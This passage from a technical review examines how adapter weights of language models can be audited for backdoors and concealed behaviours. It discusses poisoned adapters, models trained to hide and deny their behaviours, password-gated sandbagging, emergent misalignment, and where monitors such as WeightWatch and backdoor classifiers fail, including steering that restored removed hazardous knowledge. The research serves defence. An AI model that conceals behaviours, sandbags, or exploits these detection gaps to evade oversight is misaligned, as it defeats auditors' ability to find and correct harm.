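Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues used this technique on poisoned adapters for Llama 3.2 3B. They took the strongest output direction of the update to the attention output projection at layer 21, listed its 20 highest-scoring tokens, and recorded the position of the first token from the "HACK" family. If the list had no such token, they recorded the position as 21.

| Adapters | Average position | Share with a payload token in the list |
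|---|---|---|
| Clean | 21.0 | None, apart from rounding |
| 1% poisoned examples | 20.35 | 3–65% |
| 3% poisoned examples | 9.59 | At least 57% |
| 5% poisoned examples | 4.75 | At least 81% |

The last column follows from the averages because every token in the list has a position between 1 and 20. At 1% poisoning, the share could reach 65% only if every payload token found was at position 20. This method mostly fails to reveal weak backdoors, but it usually ranks the payload of a strong one near the top of the list.

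The researchers knew which word to look for. An auditor who didn't would have to read many lists, because a rank-16 adapter covering all of Llama 3.1 8B has 64 updates that write to the residual stream, which gives 1,024 output directions with two ends each. "HACKED" would stand out in any of these lists, but "benign", the payload in Lelle's filter, would not because it is an ordinary label.

The probe also used only the positive end of each list, and Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues don't explain how they chose the sign. If they left it to the software, some payloads they counted as absent may have been at the other end. They also didn't remove the direction to see whether the backdoor stopped working.

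### Combining the words from many directions

Swadha and colleagues tested vocabulary readings on a much larger scale, with adapters that encode skill documents (written instructions for a class of tasks). A hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network, produced a rank-8 adapter for Qwen3-8B from each document. The updates for different skills were very similar (average cosine similarity 0.88), so Swadha and colleagues first subtracted the average update, which left only 11.6% of the total squared size.

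They then scored the vocabulary against the output directions of all 72 updates that write to the residual stream, and weighted the scores by singular value. Of the 40 highest-scoring words for an adapter, 73% occurred in its own document and 11% in other test documents. When they did not subtract the average, the figures were 40% and 8%. An adapter's strongest directions may largely reflect what it shares with other adapters, so an auditor needs a comparison group here too.

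The words identify a document's subject much better than they identify its instructions. For example, "password" and "send" could come from an instruction to send passwords to a stranger or from one never to send them. A language model trained to write the document from the keywords recovered 16% of the key instructions in 37 test documents, while methods that ran the adapted model recovered 39 to 44%. Even these tests were favourable, because most of the adapters had been trained in a way that made them store the text itself. The same methods recovered 1 to 2% of a document's instructions from adapters trained only on answers shaped by that document.

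### Why a singular direction may not be a behaviour

Consider an update to a 2 × 2 matrix with two jobs. For an ordinary question, represented by the input (1, 0), it adds (1, 0). For a trigger, represented by (0, 1), it adds (0.6, 0.8). The update has the rows (1, 0.6) and (0, 0.8), and its SVD is as follows:

| Piece | Singular value | Input direction | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.89, 0.45) |
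| 2 | 0.63 | (0.71, −0.71) | (0.45, −0.89) |

Each piece mixes the two jobs. The first responds equally to the question and the trigger, and adds a blend of the two outputs. The second responds to the difference between the question and the trigger. The SVD can't recover the original jobs because their output vectors overlap, with a cosine similarity of 0.6, and it returns only perpendicular directions. If the auditor discards the smaller piece, the update adds (0.8, 0.4) for both inputs and no longer distinguishes them. The matrix is also the sum of the two original jobs, but it equals infinitely many other sums of two overlapping pieces, and nothing in the matrix shows which sum is right.

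Near-equal singular values cause another problem. Compare these two updates:

- Update P has the rows (2.01, 0) and (0, 1.99).
- Update Q has the rows (2, 0.01) and (0.01, 2).

P and Q differ by at most 0.01 in any entry, and both have singular values of 2.01 and 1.99. The singular directions of P are (1, 0) and (0, 1), while those of Q are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), a rotation of 45 degrees. A small amount of noise in training could therefore change which directions the auditor sees, and so change the word lists.

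Comparing whole spaces avoids this instability. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) compares the spaces spanned by the top few singular directions using principal angles, which are the angles between the best-matched directions of two spaces. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) uses a single number, the average squared cosine of these angles:

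similarity = ‖U₁ᵀU₂‖²_F / m,

where U₁ and U₂ hold m perpendicular directions of length 1 for each space. For P and Q, the first output directions have a squared cosine of only 0.5, but the two-dimensional spaces are identical and the similarity is 1. The cost is that a space doesn't have a single word list, so the auditor gains stability and loses the simple reading.

The size of a singular value can also be misleading, because it measures the effect on an input of length 1 in a particular direction, and real inputs have larger components in some directions than in others. For example, if the singular values are 3 and 1 and a typical input has components of 0.1 and 2 along the two input directions, the pieces contribute 0.3 and 2, so the piece with the smaller singular value has the greater effect.

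*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports causal evidence that the average input matters. If μ is the average input to a matrix, the update adds ΔWμ plus a part that varies from token to token. The experiments covered 18 models and adapters for seven behaviours, four that the paper calls traits and three that it calls transformations. Keeping only the constant part preserved 88% of the adapter's gain on the traits and 92% on the transformations. Removing the constant part left 33% and 57%. (The shares add up to more than 100%, so one can't divide the behaviour neatly between the two parts.) The constant part is

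ΔWμ = σ₁(v₁·μ)u₁ + … + σᵣ(vᵣ·μ)uᵣ,

which is generally a mixture of the output directions. The auditor needs to run the model to find μ, so a static audit would miss the mixture.

Finally, behaviours can extend over many layers. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Surgery*, found that the main output directions of an adapter for Qwen3-8B were much more alike across layers than random directions would be. An auditor who interprets each matrix separately may therefore count one effect dozens of times. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) shows the sizes of the updates in 100 rank-1 adapters, each trained on a hidden topic. The sizes vary enough between adapters to suggest that the topic has no consistent location. Both findings come from examining the weights, without testing what the directions do.

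### Keeping only the strongest piece

An informal experiment, published as a forum post, tested whether the strongest pieces of an adapter can expose a behaviour that the full adapter conceals. It used AuditBench, a collection of 56 language models with 14 hidden behaviours. AuditBench's developers used LoRA to train in each behaviour, with either synthetic documents that describe it or chat transcripts that demonstrate it, and then trained the models not to disclose it.

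In an example adapter, most updates had a stable rank between 1 and 2. The experimenters guessed that the strongest component of each update held the hidden behaviour and the weaker ones held the training against confessing it. They kept only the strongest component of every update and gave each model 15 prompts asking about unusual tendencies. GPT-5 read the answers and proposed ten possible behaviours. An attempt counted as a success if a separate model judged any of them correct. They repeated the procedure nine times.

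The success rate was 85 to 98% for models trained on documents, but only 18 to 38%, close to the baseline, for those trained on transcripts. One model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. With the full adapter, it answered a prompt vaguely, but with the truncated adapter it described being too agreeable with people who claimed certain professional affiliations. The method worked well for overt behaviours, such as deferring to users, but poorly for behaviours that depend on context.

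Part of the gap probably comes from how often the models confessed before they were trained not to, rather than from singular values. Before that training, the models trained on documents admitted to their behaviour 59% of the time, and those trained on transcripts 10.5%. Undoing the later training can't bring out a confession that the model would never have made. The transcript models' updates also tended to have higher stable ranks, so their strongest pieces held less of the total.

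A second test used a model trained to exploit 52 biases in reward models, which score a language model's answers during training. When the experimenters kept one piece per update, none of GPT-5's ten guesses was right. When they kept two or three pieces, three guesses were right in each case. One piece is evidently not always enough to identify a hidden behaviour, and the auditor has no rule for choosing the number in advance.

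Truncation is an intervention, so the experiment supports the causal claim that removing the weaker pieces made hidden behaviours easier to elicit in the document-trained models. It doesn't establish that the strongest piece holds the behaviour and the others hold the concealment. Truncation also makes every update smaller, and the experimenters did not test shrinking all the pieces equally or removing only the strongest. The training against confession may be easier to disrupt than the behaviour. Even a truncated adapter has one direction for every matrix it covers, so the experiment doesn't link the behaviour to any particular direction.

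### Scoring each piece on a task

Tian and colleagues estimate the importance of each piece from its effect on a task. They start from the gradient G, a matrix showing how much the loss (the model's error on known answers) changes with each entry of the update. The score for piece k is the absolute value of

gₖ = uₖᵀGvₖ,

averaged over 128 examples. It measures how quickly the loss would change if one adjusted σₖ while keeping the directions fixed. The method therefore needs example data and gradients from the running model, neither of which a static audit has.

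The scores would also be likely to miss a backdoor. For one token, G is the product δxᵀ, where δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output. This gives

gₖ = (uₖ·δ)(vₖ·x).

A piece that responds only to a trigger has vₖ·x close to zero on ordinary examples, so its score is close to zero no matter how harmful it is. To find it, the auditor would need examples that contain the trigger.

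Even for ordinary tasks, the scores were only partly successful at identifying important pieces. Tian and colleagues trained rank-16 adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, then rescaled the singular values of the updates that write to the residual stream. In one edit, they strengthened the pieces with the highest scores and weakened those with the lowest. As a control, they made the same changes to random pieces. In a third edit, they used the sign of gₖ to move each singular value in the direction expected to reduce the loss.

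| Model and test | Unedited | Random pieces | Chosen by score | Signed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K (mathematics) | 65.7% | 66.1% | 65.9% | 61.4% |
| Llama, HumanEval (code) | 48.8% | 48.8% | 48.8% | 47.6% |
| Llama, IFEval (following instructions) | 30.5% | 30.6% | 32.1% | 22.3% |
| Llama, CommonsenseQA | 74.0% | 74.3% | 73.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 81.5% | 81.0% | 80.5% | 81.6% |
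| Qwen, HumanEval | 48.8% | 49.4% | 50.6% | 51.2% |
| Qwen, IFEval | 59.0% | 59.7% | 53.5% | 17.3% |
| Qwen, CommonsenseQA | 85.5% | 85.2% | 85.2% | 85.3% |

Choosing pieces by score beat choosing them at random in two cases, tied in two and did worse in four. Tian and colleagues report that the best edit improved on the original adapter in seven of the eight cases, but they picked the best of four edits after seeing the results. One of the seven gains came from the random control. Another, for Llama on HumanEval, was one more correct answer out of 164, and it came from a smoother version of the score-based edit that the table omits.

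The signed edit had much larger effects, raising Llama's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 4.4 points and cutting Qwen's score on IFEval by 41.7 points. This is causal evidence that the relative strengths of the pieces matter, but each edit changed hundreds of singular values at once, so the results don't show what any individual piece means.

### The best case for singular directions

In *From Weights to Concepts*, Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026) offer stronger evidence from CLIP, a model that places images and text in a shared space. They applied the SVD to the attention heads in the last four layers of its image encoder and described each output direction as a mixture of a few concepts. One direction matched shades of red and another winter scenes.

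They then tested the descriptions on pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds. Setting the singular values of the background-related directions to zero raised accuracy in the worst-performing group from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of random directions lowered it to 45.1%. Because removing random directions did not help, this is good causal evidence that the descriptions match what the directions do.

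The same approach worked poorly for unsafe content. After Gentile and colleagues suppressed the directions associated with it, unsafe text queries retrieved the matching safe image among the top ten results 29.5% of the time, up from only 29.3%. So even when a direction's word list looks plausible, removing the direction may not remove the behaviour.

These directions also came from the full pretrained weights. A language model judged most singular directions of the changes made by fine-tuning on flowers, pets or birds, including with LoRA, relevant to the new task, but the study did not remove them individually. CLIP is also unusually easy to interpret this way because its training aligns image vectors with text, and the middle layers of a language model have no comparable alignment.

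### Rank-1 adapters and sparse dictionaries

An adapter trained at rank 1 has only one input direction and one output direction in each matrix, so ties and forced right angles within a matrix are no longer a problem. Ward, Riechers and Shai (2025), in *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals*, trained such an adapter for Qwen 2.5 32B on 1,000 worked solutions from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. It covered all seven matrices in each of 64 layers, or 448 in total. On three reasoning tests it recovered 73 to 90% of the improvement from full fine-tuning. (The 73% comes from a test of only 30 problems. The base model solved 7, the rank-1 adapter 15 and the fully fine-tuned model 18.)

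At rank 1, Ax is a single number for each matrix and token. Ward and colleagues recorded these 448 numbers for each token while the model processed the training text, then gave a language model the passages where each number was largest and asked what they had in common. One direction responded to the word "Wait" and another to single-letter variables in mathematics. But the language model found a clear single meaning for only 22% of the directions, about the same share as for ordinary MLP units in the base model.

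Ward and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder to find better units. This network represents a list of numbers as a combination of a few entries from a larger learned dictionary. It represented each token's 448 numbers with about 16 active entries. The dictionary had roughly 2,000 usable entries, and the language model classified 62% of them as having a clear single meaning. One entry responded to "Hmm" and similar signs of hesitation.

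That is an argument against treating singular directions as units of meaning. Each dictionary entry can combine directions from many layers, and entries need not be perpendicular. However, the comparison relies on a language model's judgement of selected passages. It had no control dictionary trained on unrelated numbers, so it does not show how many entries would look meaningful anyway. The method also needs text to run through the model, so if a backdoor's trigger never occurs in that text, the dictionary has no activations from the backdoor to learn from.

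The causal evidence concerns groups of directions rather than their labels. Removing all the attention updates lowered the test scores but left them above the base model's, while removing all the MLP updates pushed one score below the base model's. Ward and colleagues also tried to steer the model with individual directions, but the results were inconclusive. They saw an effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to output "Wait" and reconsider its answer.

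A rank-1 adapter can also cause emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrow harmful data, such as reckless financial advice, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced this in Qwen 2.5 14B with a single rank-1 adapter, and again with rank-32 adapters on all the target matrices. Turner and colleagues had earlier linked the onset of misalignment to a sudden turn in the adapter's direction during training. Rao and colleagues alternated between training on harmful and safe financial advice, and measured how sharply the direction turned every few steps. They found turns in every phase, whether misalignment was rising or falling, and the most prominent turn did not coincide with a change in behaviour. A sharp turn is therefore not a reliable sign of misalignment, and an auditor who has only the finished adapter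 can't see it.

Results at rank 1 may not carry over to larger adapters. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), Qwen 2.5 models with adapters trained on insecure code were misaligned in 15.8% of their coherent prose responses at rank 1 and 3.1% at rank 64. The share of responses in prose also fell, from about 80% to 12%. The higher rank changed what the model learned, so a rank-1 adapter can't be read as just a simpler version of a rank-64 one.

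A high-rank adapter can act like a single direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, trained rank-64 adapters on one MLP matrix of Gemma 3 12B. The tasks included choosing consistently between risky and safe options and learning an unnamed function or city from examples. They compared the vectors the adapter added at 40 token positions, half of them in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Nearly all the vectors pointed along the same line. Replacing the adapter with one constant vector reproduced some of the learned behaviour, which is causal evidence that this direction can be enough to produce it. The results were weaker and more variable on the function task.

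For the adapter trained to choose safe options, the favoured tokens included "cautious", "clarinet" and words for reduction in several languages. Wang and colleagues could not interpret the vectors for the function and city tasks this way, although those vectors also affected behaviour. When they trained constant vectors directly, five runs on the same function produced vectors with low cosine similarity to one another. A library of known harmful directions could therefore miss a new adapter that causes the same harm through a different direction.

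Wang and colleagues' backdoor experiment is the most worrying for an auditor. They trained a constant vector, added at the last token of every prompt, to make the model choose risky options when a trigger was present and safe ones otherwise. The model chose as trained on almost all new examples of the same kind, with or without the trigger. A constant vector has no input direction, so it can't detect the trigger. The base model's attention seems to detect it, because the backdoor stopped working when they replaced the last token's query vectors in every layer with those of the base model. If an adapter worked the same way, an auditor could interpret all of its directions correctly and find none that responded to the trigger.

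## Finding harmful behaviour that nobody has labelled

Many harmful adapters have no trigger. Such an adapter can make a model comply with dangerous requests it would otherwise refuse, give slanted advice, or recover knowledge that its developers tried to remove, and it can do so on any prompt. Behavioural testing is more likely to catch these adapters than backdoors, provided the auditor asks about the right subject. A static audit is less likely to catch them than backdoors, because most of its detectors were trained on labelled backdoors.

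### Why a backdoor classifier may miss them

Every poisoned adapter used to train PEFTGuard, Z-PEFT and the WSD detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues had a trigger. In PADBench, a poisoned adapter learns an ordinary task plus a few poisoned examples, so a classifier learns what those examples add to an ordinary update. An adapter trained entirely on harmful answers learns one consistent behaviour, as a clean adapter does, and the classifier was trained on nothing that would lead it to flag such an adapter.

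Detectors that use only spectral statistics also cannot distinguish an adapter from its negative. Putterman, Lim and colleagues point out in *Learning on LoRAs* that reversing the sign of one factor leaves every singular value unchanged but can completely change what the adapter does. Suppose an adapter makes a model refuse dangerous requests more often. Reversing the sign of every B turns each ΔW into −ΔW, which may well make the model refuse them less often. The two adapters have the same norms, concentration, entropy, effective rank and kurtosis, so WSD and Z-PEFT would give them the same score. Adding the output directions alone would not help, because the SVD does not determine their signs. An auditor would have to consider input and output directions together.

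Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, trained harmful adapters without triggers and tried to detect them. All were for Llama 3.2 3B and updated the query and value projections at rank 8. Ten healthy adapters learned to imitate the preferred answers in a public dataset of human judgements. Paul trained eight harmful ones with direct preference optimization (DPO), which teaches a model to favour one answer in a pair, and swapped the labels so that they favoured the more harmful answer. Models with these adapters complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful instructions on average, compared with 11.2% for models with the healthy adapters. Six more DPO adapters learned to favour the less helpful answer.

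A logistic regression separated healthy adapters from altered ones with an AUC of 1.00, but the test set had only 11 adapters. The healthy adapters were all trained by imitation and none by DPO, so the classifier may have detected the training method rather than the harm. DPO adapters trained on the same pairs with correct labels would have tested this, but the study included none.

The comparison between the two DPO groups avoids that problem. The AUC was again 1.00, on five test adapters, and fell to 0.83 with only the value updates and 0.50 with only the query updates. But the two groups learned from different conversations, so a classifier could separate them by subject without detecting the reversed preferences.

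A pilot with seven adapters suggests that simple thresholds are unreliable. After 600 training steps, when the behaviour had changed the most, the overall norm and both measures of effective dimension were within 4% of the healthy average. A classifier could still separate the groups using the pattern across layers.

Paul also built ten adapters by writing a steering direction into the weights, without training. A classifier trained on the DPO adapters scored all ten below every DPO adapter, for an AUC of 0.00. The steered adapters produced only incoherent text at every strength, so they weren't working examples of harm, and their low scores don't establish that the classifier fails to generalize. The comparison with DPO adapters also doesn't show whether the steered adapters would have scored above healthy ones.

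### How WeightWatch works

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, do without labelled adapters altogether. They start from the idea that the strongest directions of an update correspond to what fine-tuning taught the model. Their method, WeightWatch, raises an alarm when an input activates one of those directions to an unusual degree:

1. Subtract the base weights from the fine-tuned weights for the attention output projection and the MLP down projection in each layer.
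2. Compute the SVD of each difference and keep the 20 strongest output directions, which gives 40 per layer.
3. Run the model on ordinary conversations. After each layer except the last three, compute the cosine similarity between every token's residual-stream vector and each direction, and record the lowest and highest values. Tokens from the user and from the model have separate ranges.
4. Run the model on a new input. If any token's similarity falls outside the recorded range by more than 0.01, flag the input and widen the range to include the new value.

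If the similarities for one direction run from −0.10 to 0.25 in ordinary conversations, for example, a token at 0.40 raises the alarm.

WeightWatch gets its directions from the weights, but to raise an alarm it must run the model, first on a large body of ordinary text and then on the input that brings out the behaviour. It is therefore not a purely static audit, and an auditor with only the adapter file would get a list of directions but no verdict. The list would be empty for some adapters, including Paul's and the standard ones in PADBench, because they update only the query and value projections and leave the two matrices that WeightWatch examines unchanged.

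The false-positive rate has a simple limit. Suppose the model has processed n − 1 ordinary inputs. If a new ordinary input comes from the same source, it is equally likely to take any of the n places in a ranking by similarity to one direction. It therefore sets a new maximum with probability 1/n and a new minimum with probability 1/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most

2t/n.

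With 29 monitored layers, Llama 2 7B has 1,160 directions. After 45,000 conversations, the limit is 5.2%, or twice that with separate ranges for the user and the model. The measured rates were far lower, probably because many directions respond to the same inputs and because of the 0.01 margin.

### Detecting backdoors as they activate

Zhong and Raghunathan tested WeightWatch on versions of Llama 2 7B that comply with harmful requests when a trigger is present. They recorded the normal ranges on two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and UltraChat. They measured false positives on held-out conversations and on MMLU, a set of exam questions. The table shows how often the method had flagged a triggered prompt before the model began to answer and by the end of the answer.

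| Training method | Trigger | Models | Before answer | By end of answer | False positives, chats | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | One word | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.36% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | Three words together | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.38% | 0.20% |
| LoRA | Any of three words | 1 | 27% | 67% | 0.24% | 0.33% |
| LoRA | "Current year: 2024" | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.42% | 0.39% |
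| LoRA | "Discussing OpenAI" | 1 | 97% | 100% | 0.20% | 0.20% |
| Full fine-tuning | One word | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.56% | 0.12% |
| Full fine-tuning | Two words together | 15 | 100% | 100% | 0.59% | 0.10% |
| Full fine-tuning | Either of two words | 15 | 93% | 93% | 0.60% | 0.07% |
| Reinforcement learning on poisoned feedback | One phrase or string | 5 | 99.7% | 99.8% | 0.70% | 0.26% |

(The 15 models in each full fine-tuning row are five checkpoints from each of three training runs.)

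These results are strong for a method that has never been trained on a backdoor. BEAT, a detector that uses only a model's answers, caught between 0.3% and 32% of triggered prompts on the five models in the last row, at a false-positive rate of 2%.

However, WeightWatch flagged only 67% of triggered completions from the LoRA adapter with three alternative triggers, although the paper's summary claims 93 to 100% in all nine settings. Zhong and Raghunathan attribute this to the adapter's trigger words, which included "2024" and "OpenAI". Both are common in the calibration conversations, so their effect counted as normal. Common words can't be the whole explanation, because when the researchers trained another adapter with made-up words, WeightWatch still flagged only 70% by the end of the answer, though the share flagged before the answer roughly doubled to 53%.

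After a trigger raises an alarm, step 4 widens the range to include it, so the same trigger may go unnoticed the next time. The operator therefore has to act on the first alarm.

### Removed knowledge

Unlearning is further training meant to remove a subject or ability from a model. It changes behaviour without a trigger phrase, so it is the closest case in Zhong and Raghunathan's study to harmful behaviour that nobody has labelled. They treated questions about the removed subject as the inputs to detect.

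| Model | Removed content | Before answer | By end of answer | False positives, chats | False positives, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WHP (Llama 2 7B) | Harry Potter | 86% | 91% | 1.79% | 0.72% |
| Zephyr-RMU (Zephyr 7B) | Hazardous biology and cybersecurity | 34% | 36% | 0.74% | 0.72% |
| Circuit Breaker (Llama 3 8B) | Harmful content in general | 89% | 95% | 0.90% | 0.91% |

The researchers had first removed the relevant subjects from the calibration conversations, using a language model to find them. An auditor who doesn't know what an adapter changes can't do this. If the changed behaviour occurs in the calibration text, the similarities it produces become part of the normal range. WeightWatch only detects inputs that are unusual for a particular model. An adapter that slants every answer might therefore never raise an alarm, because it would affect every calibration conversation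 too.

An auditor can learn more about what the directions do from steering experiments. When an input was flagged, Zhong and Raghunathan removed the residual stream's component along the flagged directions. Unlearning had lowered Zephyr-RMU's score on a test of hazardous biology from 63.7 to 31.2, and steering raised it to 39.7. Steering with narrower normal ranges raised it to 56.2, recovering 77% of the loss, but increased the false-positive rate to 8.5%. When they steered the Circuit Breaker model and also prefilled its answer with an agreeable opening sentence, it complied with 82% of harmful requests, whereas prefilling alone had never worked.

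This is causal evidence that the directions control access to the removed content. It also suggests that an adapter could restore dangerous knowledge by cancelling a few directions, without itself containing any biology. The study did not test such an adapter, and steering doesn't always work. When steered, the WHP model started mentioning Harry Potter again but attributed the books to R. L. Stine.

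### Auditing models with no known fault

Zhong and Raghunathan also tried to find out what fine-tuning had taught three released models, OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They passed a million conversations through each model and collected those with the highest and lowest similarity to each direction. GPT-5.1 then summarized ten examples from each end in at most ten words. Because nobody has a complete list of the behaviours these models learned, the audit's detection and false-positive rates can't be measured.

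The summaries led to some correct predictions. Emoji were mentioned in the summaries of 26 directions for Qwen, one for OLMo and two for Llama, and Qwen used emoji most often, in 50% of its answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama. But OLMo used emoji more often than Llama despite having fewer emoji directions, so the counts are at best a rough guide.

OLMo's training data is public, so auditors can check whether topics in the data appear in the summaries. Political material made up 1.7 to 3.7% of the samples examined but appeared in no summary, while prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up about 0.1% and appeared in three. Zhong and Raghunathan reply that data in the training set need not change behaviour, and that tests of behaviour are the better standard. That is fair, but it means an auditor can't treat a topic's absence from the summaries as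 evidence that the model never trained on it.

The short summaries also lose information. For one Llama direction, two of the ten conversations at the low end were about Chinese political doctrine and the others about programming, Japanese and history, but the ten-word summary mentioned only cut-off sentences. A summary could omit a harmful behaviour in the same way, and the method can't find a behaviour that never occurs in the million conversations.

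### Novelty is a poor guide to harm

An auditor without labelled examples of harm could look for adapters unlike the others. In *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights*, Africa, Heine and colleagues (2026) tested this idea without running any model. They aim to screen image-model adapters for the ability to produce child sexual abuse material, where generating a test image may itself be illegal. As a stand-in for harmful adapters, which they did not train, they used adapters trained on harmless synthetic faces of different apparent ages and compared these with adapters for birds, scenes, textures and other subjects.

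The method takes the strongest output direction from each update to a value projection that connects the text prompt to the image. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, this gives 16 directions, or 12,480 numbers per adapter. The novelty detection test left out one category at a time and measured how well distance from the remaining adapters identified it. The AUC was 0.96 for textures and 0.92 for scenes, which are visually distinctive, but 0.49, no better than chance, for age, the attribute that mattered for safety.

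With labels, the same numbers worked very well. A classifier trained on 300 face adapters distinguished three age groups with an average AUC of 0.993. On 627 adapters for unrelated subjects, it never assigned an age group with a probability above 0.7, so the true rate of such mistakes is probably below 0.5%. Hiding the age behind a trigger made the task harder. Among 60 such adapters, the average AUC was 0.83, ranging from 0.96 for children to 0.68 for the middle group. (Africa and colleagues compare this with a chance level of 0.33, but chance for an AUC is 0.5 however many classes there are.)

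Training on a harmless stand-in is a sensible way around the lack of labelled harmful examples, and it could suit other subjects that researchers can't safely reproduce. But the method hasn't been tested on its actual target, adapters that combine children with sexual content, because neither the training nor the test data contains that combination.

### Predicting what an adapter learned

A more general approach is to train a network that takes adapter weights as input and predicts what the adapter learned. Putterman and colleagues designed one, GL-net, whose predictions do not depend on the choice of factors. It multiplies B on the left by a learned matrix Φ and A on the right by a learned matrix Ψᵀ, then multiplies the results:

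(ΦB)(AΨᵀ) = Φ(BA)Ψᵀ.

The result depends only on BA. Φ and Ψ are chosen so that the product is only about 32 × 32, which is small enough for an ordinary network to process, and the full update never has to be built.

GL-net predicted attributes such as facial hair with 91% accuracy on 3,900 Stable Diffusion adapters, each trained on photographs of one celebrity. A network given the raw factors scored 72%. Putterman and colleagues also trained 2,000 adapters for the language model Qwen2 1.5B on science questions, each with a random selection from 19 sources. The table compares predictions of an adapter's test score with predictions of which sources it was trained on. R² is the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explain.

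| Input to the network | Science test score (R²) | Training sources (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw factors | 0.107 | 51.6% |
| Singular values | 0.983 | 55.1% |
| Full updates | 0.981 | 62.5% |
| Factors, through GL-net | 0.987 | 60.5% |

The networks predicted an adapter's performance almost perfectly, but they could barely predict what data it had learned from, which an auditor needs to know more. Singular values alone are enough to predict performance, perhaps because better-trained adapters have larger updates, so accuracy in predicting one property is weak evidence of accuracy in predicting another.

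Han and colleagues observe that most networks of this kind still take raw factors as input. Their later method showed a similar gap, predicting science scores well but the emotional content of training text poorly. Putterman and colleagues' main experiments cover only ordinary images and science questions, with nothing harmful or concealed. These networks can also predict only the properties they were trained to predict, so a network with outputs for 19 science sources has no output for "weakens refusals".

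### Asking a model to describe its own change

A method that describes changes in words would not need a fixed list of answers. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues train a second adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe how it has changed. They fine-tune many copies of one base model, each with a known change, then attach the same second adapter to all of them and train it to produce the right description for each. They then attach it to a fine-tuned model it wasn't trained on and ask that model how it has changed. This method also requires running the model.

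In the main test, each of 4,760 rank-1 adapters made a model bring up a particular topic, such as basketball, but only when the prompt began with a secret code. Goel and colleagues trained the describing adapter on 4,660 of these and asked models with the other 100, "What topic were you trained on?" A language model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for similarity to the true topic. Qwen3 4B averaged 4.76 with the describing adapter and 1.21 without it, and Gemma 3 4B averaged 4.82 with it and 1.12 without. When the trigger was an invisible character instead of a code, scores on Qwen were still at least 4.58.

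These changes were concealed in that ordinary questions seldom revealed the topic, but they were not harmful, and nobody had trained the models to lie about them. The method also failed to identify the triggers. When Goel and colleagues trained the describing adapter to report the three-digit code, it was right for none of the 100 test adapters on any of five base models. They suggest that a model can report a behaviour just by producing some version of it, but to find the trigger it must work backwards from whatever detects the trigger.

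If the scores are whole numbers, an average of 4.76 means that between 6% and 24% of the descriptions fell short of full marks, though some of these may have been close to the truth. The error rate is far higher on unfamiliar changes. Goel and colleagues trained a second describing adapter to report the headline behind a set of news stories, and it averaged 4.22 on Qwen. But when they applied the topic adapter to models trained on news, it averaged 1.25, so at most 6% of its answers can have earned full marks. The news adapter did no better on hidden topics.

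An auditor would find these errors hard to spot, because the topic adapter has learned to name a topic for any model. Every adapter tested in the main experiments has a hidden topic, so the results don't show how often the method would wrongly report one in a harmless adapter. This would be easy to test, and an auditor would need the result before acting on any description.

*Introspection Adapters* (2026) extends the approach to a wider range of behaviours. Its training models include 28 "sandbaggers", which answer mathematics questions correctly only when given a password, so concealed ability is among the changes the adapter is trained to describe. A second training stage uses pairs of descriptions, one correct and one belonging to an unrelated behaviour. According to *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), this stage is meant to reduce hallucinated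 self-reports, which suggests that false descriptions remained a problem after the first stage.

The second study is about changes in a model's alignment that its trainer did not intend. These are particularly hard for any method that learns from labelled descriptions, because the label records what the trainer intended. In emergent misalignment, for example, a model trained on insecure code also gives harmful answers elsewhere. If its label mentions only the code, a describing adapter can get a perfect score without reporting those answers.

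## Higher ranks and full fine-tuning

Auditing an update takes more work as its rank increases, but some parts of the work grow much faster than others. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers with seven weight matrices each, and its internal vectors have 4,096 entries. A rank-16 adapter covering all 224 matrices has at most 224 × 16 = 3,584 directions. Full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the rank, so it can change the same matrices in up to 224 × 4,096 = 917,504 directions, or 256 times as many.

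### Computing, classifying and reading

An auditor can still compute all of those directions. For a square matrix of width 4,096, the QR shortcut takes roughly 2 million operations at rank 16 and 34 billion at rank 2,048, ignoring constant factors. Decomposing the full matrix directly takes roughly 4,096³, or 69 billion, so the shortcut saves little computation at high rank. Direct decomposition is slower but practical. *Beyond LoRA vs. Full Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports every singular value of 588 updates from full fine-tuning.

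Running the PEFTGuard or Z-PEFT classifier takes about the same compute at every rank, because their inputs have a fixed size for each base model.

Reading time rises in proportion to the number of directions. At one minute each, a person could read 3,584 directions in about 60 hours, but 917,504 would take more than seven years of full-time work. A language model could read them faster, but if it wrongly flagged 1% of them as suspicious, the auditor would have to check about 9,200 false alarms for a single model.

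### Detection at different ranks

Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on rank-256 adapters and tested it at eight other ranks. Pitzalis and colleagues left out one rank at a time and trained Z-PEFT on the rest.

| Rank tested | PEFTGuard accuracy | PEFTGuard AUC | Z-PEFT AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.67% | 1.000 | 1.000 |
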